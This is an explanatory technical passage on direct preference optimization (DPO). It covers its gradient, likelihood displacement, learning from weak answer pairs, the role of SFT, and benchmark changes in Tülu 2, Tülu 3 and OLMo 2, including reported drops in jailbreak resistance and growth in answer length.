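$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

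Each DPO step pushes the probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ up and that of the rejected answer $y_l$ down. SFT on the chosen answers would include only the upward push, with the same weight for every example. DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. As the model learns a pair, its weight shrinks and training concentrates on other pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the model's output could degenerate.

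This invented example uses $\beta = 0.1$. The log probabilities are large negative numbers because any particular long answer is very improbable.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before DPO | −100 | −90 |
| Log-probability after DPO | −102 | −120 |
| Implicit reward after DPO | −0.2 | −3.0 |

The margin (the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's) has grown from 0 to 2.8. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.059 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.057, so this pair now has little influence on training. The chosen answer is now less than a seventh as likely as before, even though the model has learned the pair very well as judged by the loss.

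The model could have reached the same margin, and the same loss, by raising the chosen answer's log-probability to −72 and leaving the rejected answer's unchanged.

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however badly the SFT model ranks it, because all implicit rewards start at 0. This pair therefore started at only 0.5, even though the SFT model gave the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one.

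### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even though the loss is also falling. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, other answers become more likely.

Preference training made Zephyr less likely to write the chosen answers. On the model card's held-out pairs, the average implicit reward was −4.52 for chosen answers and −8.32 for rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means the chosen answers had lost about 45 units of log-probability since SFT and the rejected answers about 83. For a 300-token answer, a loss of 45 units makes each token about 14% less likely on average. Zephyr's chat scores still rose, so it can't have improved by becoming more likely to write the chosen answers and must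 have learned something more general from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

Part of the cause lies in the SFT stage. *From r to Q* (2024) considers the average change in log-probability over answers that the reference model itself would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \le 0$$

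A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't rise above zero. If SFT has already taught the reference model to write answers like the chosen ones, almost any later change will make those answers less likely on average. In the summarization experiment in *From r to Q*, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell when SFT came first, but the chosen answers' rewards stayed above zero without SFT.

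Another cause is the way language models turn scores into probabilities. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes the least likely one down. This raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token's score rises most. A step of size 1 on the scores would change the probabilities to about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle token loses about half its probability even though no example included it.

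DPO keeps pushing rejected answers down after they have become improbable, so the effect builds up. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured this in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. The paper proposes weakening the downward push once a rejected answer is very unlikely.

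Displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability during training, does harm only if that probability moves to worse answers. Razin and colleagues showed both harmless and harmful cases by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes". When they trained a smaller model, OLMo 1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

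They explain this geometrically. A language model stores a vector for each token, and DPO shifts the model's output in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the vectors were points on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, the direction from "Never" to "No" would also lead toward "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but when two answers are similar, subtracting their vectors cancels what they share, and the difference can point in an unexpected direction.

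For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the internal vectors the model computes for the chosen answer, $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on the highest-scoring groups made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring groups made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these changes.

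Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe prompts more often, but its refusal rate on a set of these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favor of the other, and probability shifted to harmful answers. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, after adjusting for length, fixed the problem.

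Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat training, since DPO has improved so many models. Some developers still guard against it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes adding the SFT loss on the chosen answers, weighted by 0.2, to the DPO loss. This was partly to keep those answers from losing probability. In the refusal experiment, a similar term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs led to more refusals than adding the term did.

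### Learning from two weak answers

If a model learns from the contrast between two answers, a pair might help even when neither answer is as good as what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by removing the better models' answers from UltraFeedback, so that even the chosen answers came from models weaker than the ones they were training. SFT on those chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

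Geng and colleagues showed the mechanism in a simpler experiment. They took Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which normally wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer, and trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Sections in the training answers | Sections the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
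| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

SFT taught the model to write roughly as many sections as its examples had, but DPO then taught it that more sections are better, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. Learning which direction is better lets a model go beyond its examples, but it can also make the model overdo a harmless habit.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe. They took the Tülu 3 8B model after SFT and replaced its preference data, which had relied on large models and GPT-4o's ratings. In the new data, Qwen 2.5 3B generated all the chosen answers and the 1.5B version generated all the rejected ones, with no ratings. The model's average score over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the original preference data.

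About a third of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge. Although the 3B Qwen model was weak on average, it scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the Tülu model's 31.2, so its answers may have taught some mathematics directly. A run with Llama models provides cleaner evidence. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, about the same as the Tülu SFT model's 76.0, yet training the Tülu model to prefer the 3B model's answers to those of a 1B model raised its score to 81.5.

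Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle with the correct direction $\theta^*$. Let the better teacher $\theta_c$ have cosine $\alpha_c$ and the worse one $\theta_r$ have cosine $\alpha_r$. If both have length 1, then

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^*\rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

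If the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the truth, the difference between the teachers points slightly towards the truth, so it can improve a student whose cosine is 0.8. Imitating the better teacher would lower the student's cosine towards 0.3. The teachers' errors add noise, but in a space with many dimensions they are almost always nearly at right angles to the student's errors, so they rarely reinforce them. Training still has to stop before the noise builds up.

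These results weaken the case that the preference stage only makes up for poor SFT data. DPO still helped the Tülu model after it had learned from strong example answers, and DPO with answers from the 3B Qwen model gave a larger gain than SFT on answers from the 72B version. However, the Tülu model had already had so much SFT that there was less to gain from more of it.

A contrast between answers doesn't always help, though. When Geng and colleagues paired the 72B Qwen's answers with those of the 32B or 14B models, the Tülu model became worse than it was after SFT. Both answers in a pair became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both were so much better than the Tülu model's own answers that lowering the probability of either one taught it to avoid good writing.

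*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected answers worse adds little once the contrast is large enough. Geng and colleagues also found that the benefit of a larger gap between chosen and rejected answers levels off once the gap reaches about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But their models repeatedly outdid the chosen answers, so the quality of those answers doesn't strictly limit the result. Their quality mattered mainly when they were much worse than the model's own answers.

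### Why SFT comes first

Mistral 7B performed very poorly when Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT. In one example, the model solved a riddle about overtaking a runner in a race but then kept printing the markers that open each speaker's turn, because it hadn't learned the chat template. *KTO* (2024) describes the same kind of failure in other models, which rambled and invented whole conversations when trained with DPO but not SFT.

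The DPO gradient may explain this. Both answers in a pair follow the template and end with the same marker, so training raises the marker's probability in one answer and lowers it in the other. Features that the two answers share therefore get no consistent push. Meta's engineers ran into this problem with Llama 3, where including the formatting tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, so they left those tokens out. SFT has no such conflict because it trains the model to produce everything in the example answer. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that SFT can make new behavior possible, while preference optimization on a fixed dataset usually adjusts behavior the model already has.

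Whether a model can learn from feedback without SFT depends on the method, although Tunstall and colleagues concluded that models can't do it at all. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, worked about as well without SFT as with it in Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) tested Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback without SFT. DPO again did badly, but KTO and another method, CPO, scored about as well as an SFT model. CPO still involves some SFT, though, because its loss includes an SFT term.

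In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference optimization. They used between 100 and 20,000 examples and models with up to 8 billion parameters, training each model on only one of four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, instruction-following or grade-school maths). Because preference pairs replaced SFT examples instead of adding to them, this is another way to separate the effect of comparisons from that of more data. The amounts of data don't match exactly, since a pair contains two answers and an SFT example only one.

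SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more, the best results usually came when most of the examples were preference pairs. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Skipping SFT hurt performance, especially in maths. The base model often replied with just a number or a phrase, and even 10,000 preference pairs didn't reliably teach it to work through a problem in the required format. Giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT fixed this and improved GSM8K results by 15 to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues think the penalty for moving away from the reference model was part of the problem, because step-by-step solutions were so unlike the base model's usual replies. Lowering $\beta$, which relaxes that penalty, helped slightly.

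Preference pairs are usually cheaper too. When GPT-4o produced the maths data, an SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference label cost $0.0011. Published estimates for human work are closer, at $0.50 to $1 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison. But in maths, the best split of the budget between SFT and preference data was only modestly better than spending all of it on SFT.

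## Which benchmark scores rise, stay flat or fall?

DPO raises scores on chat tests in nearly every comparison, and with newer training data it usually raises scores on maths and instruction-following too. Recall of facts hardly changes. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something harmful) falls, and in one family of models, scores on questions in languages other than English also fell. Most of this evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which published scores from before and after DPO for Tülu 2 in 2023, Tülu 3 in 2024 and OLMo 2 in 2025.

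### Tülu 2: better chat scores, worse multilingual ones

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, built Tülu 2 on Meta's Llama 2 base models. They ran SFT on about 326,000 examples, mostly in English. For DPO they copied Zephyr's recipe, with three passes over UltraFeedback, and used the same settings for all three model sizes. Each cell in the table gives the score after SFT, then the score after DPO.

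| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 win rate (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| HumanEval | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
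| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at the middle size and 8.5 at 70B. The gain is smallest at 70B partly because a win rate can't go above 100%. DPO cut the number of comparisons that the model failed to win by 43% at 7B and 63% at 70B. MT-Bench also uses GPT-4 as the judge, but its scores rose only at the two larger sizes and were flat at 7B, where AlpacaEval improved most. DPO also made the answers longer, which may have helped on AlpacaEval.

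Ivison and colleagues concluded that DPO did not significantly change the models' capabilities, except in languages other than English. No MMLU score moved by more than half a point, which fits that conclusion. The GSM8K changes are too small to mean much. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be on a sample of 200 problems, where the largest change, 3.5 points, would be only seven problems. The BBH scores fit less well, since they fell by 3.0 points at 7B and 2.4 at 70B.

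The multilingual loss is much larger. In TydiQA, the model uses a passage to answer a question in the same language. DPO lowered the score by 1.9 points at 7B, 13.5 at 13B and 17.8 at 70B. Ivison and colleagues had not deliberately included multilingual data in either training stage. They think DPO on mostly English text made text in other languages even less like the models' training data, and that adding multilingual data to both stages might significantly improve the scores. SFT had already lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 62.6 to 53.6.

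A shortage of multilingual data doesn't explain why the loss grew with size, since all three models trained on the same data. The scoring may be part of the reason. TydiQA measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is a two-word name. A model that writes only the name scores 100. A model that puts the name in a ten-word sentence has $P = 0.2$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 33 for an equally correct answer. DPO lengthened the models' English answers more at 13B and 70B than at 7B, which matches the pattern of losses on TydiQA. This is only a guess, though, because the paper doesn't report how long the TydiQA answers were.

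Lambert and colleagues also did not test the remedy in Tülu 3. They used multilingual prompts from the Aya collection in both SFT and DPO, but did not measure performance in languages other than English.

The 70B model's average fell from 73.8 to 72.1 after DPO, but without TydiQA it would have risen from 77.2 to 78.2. The average covers every test in the table except MT-Bench, with ToxiGen counted as the percentage of answers that aren't toxic. The 13B average barely changed. At 7B, the average of the seven scores rose from 54.7 to 57.1, although the paper prints the second figure as 56.3.

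### Tülu 3: gains in maths and instruction-following

Tülu 3 used newer base models, nearly three times as many SFT examples and much broader preference data, and its scores changed on more benchmarks.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
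| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 | – |
| BBH | 69.7 → 68.7 | 82.6 → 84.8 | 88.0 → 88.8 |
| DROP | 61.3 → 62.5 | 77.2 → 74.1 | – |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| HumanEval+ (same problems, stricter checks) | 81.4 → 78.6 | 87.3 → 88.4 | 93.3 → 93.9 |
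| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |
| **Average** | 60.6 → 64.7 | 72.6 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 |

The 8B model made large gains on both maths tests, where Tülu 2's gains had been negligible. One possible reason is that the pool of preference prompts included about 35,000 maths problems, while UltraFeedback is mostly general conversation.

The larger models gained less on several tests because they started higher. At 70B, IFEval rose by only half a point and GSM8K by 2.4, while DROP and PopQA fell by 3.1 and 2.3 points. At 405B, the MATH score fell by 3.5 points, though it had risen by 10.5 and 8.6 at the smaller sizes. Lambert and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they had tuned the 405B model's settings very little because each run was expensive. RLVR later more than made up the loss.

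### How much of the average is AlpacaEval?

An average over twelve tests can hide a single large change. The 8B model's twelve changes, in order of size, add up as follows:

$$21.1 + 10.5 + 9.3 + 8.3 + 8.1 + 2.8 + 1.2 + 0 - 1.0 - 2.3 - 2.8 - 5.9 = 49.3$$

Scores on the twelve benchmarks rose by 49.3 points in total, an average of 4.1. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 21.1 of those points, or 43%, and the other eleven benchmarks gained 2.6 points on average. AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of the twelve that depends on an LLM judge's preferences, and Lambert and colleagues also used an LLM judge's preferences to choose the training pairs.

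AlpacaEval's share is even larger in the bigger models.

| Tülu 3 model | Average gain | Share from AlpacaEval 2 | Average gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.1 | 43% | 2.6 |
| 70B | 3.6 | 54% | 1.8 |
| 405B | 2.2 | 89% | 0.3 |

At 405B parameters, the gains and losses on the nine other tests nearly cancel out. Based on Tülu 3 alone, DPO may add little besides chat quality once a model is large enough.

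The OLMo 2 results are a reason to doubt that. The Allen Institute followed the Tülu 3 recipe but started from its own base models instead of Meta's. The preference pairs included answers from early OLMo 2 SFT models. The next table shows the change from SFT to DPO that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports on ten of the same tests.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +26.8 | +27.2 |
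| IFEval | +16.6 | +6.1 | +11.6 | +11.4 |
| GSM8K | +6.9 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| MATH | +0.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +10.9 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.3 | +7.4 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| MMLU | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| BBH | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| DROP | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Safety | −3.3 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| **Average** | +3.7 | +4.5 | +5.4 | +7.1 |

Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gains are 3.3, 3.0, 3.0 and 4.8 points, with the largest OLMo 2 model gaining the most. How much room SFT leaves for improvement probably matters more than model size. After SFT, the 32B OLMo 2 model scored 72.4 on IFEval, about the same as the 8B Tülu 3 model and ten points below the 70B one. After DPO, it scored 83.8, slightly above the 70B Tülu 3 model's 82.6.

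These results show that the pattern holds on other base models, but they aren't fully independent because the same institute ran both projects with the same judge and nearly the same tests.

### Do knowledge scores really stay the same?

In Tülu 3, preference optimization raised MMLU scores at all three model sizes, by 2.8, 4.4 and 2.2 points. The gain at 8B may be larger, because other tables in the paper list the same SFT model's MMLU score as 62.1 instead of 65.9. Tülu 2's MMLU scores, however, support the common view that preference optimization doesn't change a model's knowledge.

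PopQA tests recall more directly. The model sees 15 worked examples and then has to answer without writing out any reasoning. DPO changed the score by less than half a point in five of the seven models tested (three Tülu 3 and four OLMo 2). Of the other two, one gained 1.0 point and Tülu 3 70B lost 2.3. These results show no sign that DPO teaches models facts of this kind, and only the Tülu 3 70B loss hints that it might make them forget any.

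MMLU tests both recall and reasoning. Tülu 2 had the model answer immediately, while Tülu 3 prompted it to summarize its reasoning first, which raised scores across the models tested. A model that has learned to write more careful reasoning can score higher with this prompt without knowing anything new. OLMo 2 used the same setup, but its 7B and 13B models scored slightly lower after DPO.

Two studies used the Tülu 3 preference data but tested MMLU in its usual format, with five worked examples and no written reasoning. In *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied Tülu 3's SFT and DPO recipes to Moxin 7B, a base model they had trained. DPO lowered its MMLU score from 60.6 to 58.4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that DPO raised the 1B OLMo 2 model's score from 40.6 to 41.8. With four other preference datasets, the change ranged from −0.5 to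 +1.0 points. The same model had gained 3.5 points on MMLU with written reasoning, although with different preference data.

The evidence is therefore consistent with DPO sometimes improving how models reason about MMLU questions while leaving their ability to recall facts about the same. No study here tests the same two checkpoints on both versions of MMLU, which would settle the question.

Moxin's other scores rose, from 83.4 to 87.2 on HellaSwag and from 60.1 to 64.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Some caution is needed because Zhao and colleagues had trained the base model on the training sets of several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. But the 1B OLMo 2 model made similar gains of 3.8 points on HellaSwag and 5.5 on ARC-Challenge with the same preference data, so Moxin's unusual base training is unlikely to be the main cause.

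### TruthfulQA and the contamination of UltraFeedback

TruthfulQA scores rose more than those on any other knowledge test, by 9.3 and 12.2 points in Tülu 3 and by 4.3 to 12.2 points in OLMo 2. Many earlier results on this test are unreliable because the training data contained test questions (contamination). UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, so a model trained on it has seen those questions, several answers to each, and which answer GPT-4 rated higher. The model can learn the right answer to a question about one misconception without becoming more truthful about others.

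Ivison and colleagues noticed that UltraFeedback overlaps with TruthfulQA, so they left TruthfulQA out of every comparison involving a model trained on UltraFeedback. Zephyr's TruthfulQA score should be treated with the same caution.

Lambert and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA items, and the scores still rose, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. Some overlap could have survived, since their general check for test questions looked for runs of eight identical tokens and would miss a reworded question, but that overlap seems unlikely to produce a 12-point gain.

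The ratings are a more likely cause. Truthfulness and honesty were two of the four qualities that GPT-4o rated in the preference data, so answers that repeated a misconception would often have been rejected. Training on these preferences could directly raise the probability of the true options, which the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA measures. PopQA scores hardly changed, so the models probably became less inclined to repeat popular errors without learning many new facts. DPO may also have reversed some of the decline from SFT, since Lambert and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores fell as they added more SFT data.

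### Do the gains carry over to new tests?

Tülu 3's held-back tests show how far its gains depend on the twelve tests that guided its development. For each of five skills, the table compares one development test with one held-back test. Each cell gives the score changes from DPO at 8B and 70B.

| Skill | Test used in development | Change | Held-back test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH | +10.5, +8.6 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.7, −0.3 |
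| Instruction-following | IFEval | +8.3, +0.5 | IFEval-OOD | +6.3, −0.4 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.8, +4.4 | GPQA | −0.7, +4.7 |
| Reasoning | BBH | −2.1, −0.9 | AGIEval English | +5.6, +1.8 |
| Code | HumanEval | −2.3, −0.5 | BigCodeBench | −2.0, +10.8 |

The BBH changes differ from those in the main results because the paper contains two sets of BBH scores. The 70B model gains 2.2 points in one set and loses 0.9 in the other, so the BBH scores don't show whether DPO helped or hurt its reasoning.

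At 8B, DPO added an average of 3.4 points on the five development tests and 2.0 on the held-out ones. At 70B, it added 2.4 and 3.4 points, respectively. The average gains carry over to the held-out tests quite well, but gains in individual skills don't always.

The large gains on MATH disappeared on DeepMind Mathematics, which has 56 types of problem. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge they overfitted to MATH to some extent and suspect formatting is the main reason. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Their models tended to use LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics too, where it interfered with the reasoning and kept the marking program from finding the answer.

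The models may have become better at mathematics, with the LaTeX habit hiding the improvement on the new test, or they may have gained on MATH partly by presenting answers in the format MATH requires. The GSM8K results are some evidence for a real improvement. Answers there are plain numbers and the marking program takes the last number in the reply, yet scores rose by 8.1 points for the 8B Tülu 3 model and by 6 to 8 points for all four OLMo 2 models. But GSM8K was also one of the development tests, and it covers only school-level word problems.

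**Instruction-following.** More than a third of the 8B model's preference pairs came from prompts with explicit constraints, and most of these used the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so a gain on IFEval is unsurprising. IFEval-OOD tests 52 other constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The 8B model's score on it rose from 17.6 to 23.9 after DPO, so the model had learned something beyond the constraints in its training data. The 70B model's score didn't improve. Even after DPO, both models satisfied far fewer of the constraints in IFEval-OOD than of those in IFEval.

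**Code.** HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 8B model's loss of 2.3 points amounts to about four of them. The scoring could also contribute to the loss. Only one of the ten attempts has to pass, so a model whose attempts have become more alike can score lower even if each attempt is as good as before. In Tülu 2, HumanEval scores changed by +3.1, −0.1 and +0.4 points, which shows no consistent effect. The OLMo 2 report leaves out code because it wasn't a target for those models.

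On BigCodeBench, the 70B model solved 34 of 148 hard programming tasks after DPO, compared with 18 after SFT. That improvement accounts for about two thirds of its total gain on the held-back tests. But the 70B SFT model had solved only one more task than the 8B SFT model, a surprisingly small lead for a model nearly nine times the size. DPO may therefore have removed a specific obstacle, such as badly formatted code.

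### Safety scores fall after DPO

Safety scores fell after DPO for all seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. No other score in these tables fell for every model.

The safety score averages six tests, most of which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. More than half of the drop at 8B comes from one test, Do Anything Now, which embeds harmful requests in well-known jailbreak prompts.

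| Test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now (jailbreaks) | 88.3 → 69.7 | 93.7 → 69.0 |
| JailbreakTrigger (jailbreaks) | 95.8 → 87.0 | 95.3 → 87.0 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes) | 86.7 → 81.1 | 88.6 → 86.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 → 94.4 | 98.8 → 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest (plain and disguised requests) | 99.2 → 98.9 | 99.1 → 99.2 |
| XSTest (harmful requests and harmless lookalikes) | 90.4 → 92.4 | 91.1 → 94.9 |

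The models still refused nearly all HarmBench and WildGuardTest requests, but jailbreaks worked on them more often. XSTest scores rose at both model sizes. That benchmark penalizes models for complying with its 200 unsafe prompts and for refusing its 250 safe prompts that only sound dangerous. These results suggest that DPO made the models more willing to answer, which improved their responses to harmless questions but made them more likely to comply with disguised harmful ones.

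GPT-4o's ratings of the preference data could have caused this. It rated four qualities, but harmlessness was not one of them, so an answer that complied with a disguised harmful request might have outscored a refusal. Razin and colleagues also found that training on pairs in which both answers are refusals makes refusing less likely overall, which could be another cause. Lambert and colleagues tested neither explanation.

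Tülu 2 seems to show the opposite effect, since DPO cut the share of toxic answers on ToxiGen from 7.0% to 0.5% at 7B. But ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, not jailbreaks. Tülu 2's SFT data also had no collection devoted to safety, whereas Tülu 3's included about 111,000 prompts on safety and on declining unsuitable requests. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety data from Tülu 3's SFT at 8B, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, three times the drop from DPO. SFT had therefore already taught the Tülu 3 models to refuse, and DPO could easily weaken that behavior.

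The same thing happened in Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 7B base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in the SORRY-Bench test, and SFT cut this to 3.0% in the chat version. DPO then raised the rate, both in the chat version and in a version that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate on this test to 3.9% in the chat version and 7.6% in the reasoning version, both still above the chat version's 3.0% after SFT.

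## Are the answers better, or only longer and better presented?

DPO raised Tülu 2's win rates but also made its answers longer. The table gives the average answer lengths that Ivison and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval.

| Tülu 2 model | After SFT (characters) | After DPO (characters) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 | 1,437 | 15% |
| 13B | 1,034 | 1,414 | 37% |
| 70B | 1,011 | 1,414 | 40% |

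Ivison and colleagues don't state the unit of length, but it is almost certainly characters. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports lengths for the same 13B models of 262 tokens before DPO and 382 after. Comparing the two sets of figures gives about four characters per token.

Length explains part of why judges prefer answers from preference-trained models, and in one experiment it explains nearly all of the preference. When researchers compare answers of equal length, some of the gain usually remains. Longer answers also don't guarantee a higher win rate. The 7B Tülu 2 model's answers grew least after DPO, yet its win rate rose most. Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice the length of that model's, but its win rate in the same evaluation was only 1.2 points higher. The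 evidence on whether more of the answers are correct is weaker.

### Why preference training makes answers longer

Preference data slightly favor longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer in a pair was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by people), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers, compared by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences).

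Preference training can greatly exaggerate a small difference between chosen and rejected answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three section headings and the rejected one had two, and the model then wrote answers with 81.

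Reward models come to favor longer answers because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets and used each model to score eight answers to the same prompt. The correlation between score and length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. On most training pairs, the models gave the two answers similar scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when it was the wrong choice.

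Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the winner. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original model had learned little besides length. The result was better on Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced shorter answers than the SFT model, and LLM judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

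DPO's implicit reward can develop the same length bias. Park and colleagues found almost no correlation between implicit reward and length on answers from the training data. But on answers that the trained model wrote itself, for which DPO never gets feedback, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward.

The DPO formula may add to the problem, because an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens:

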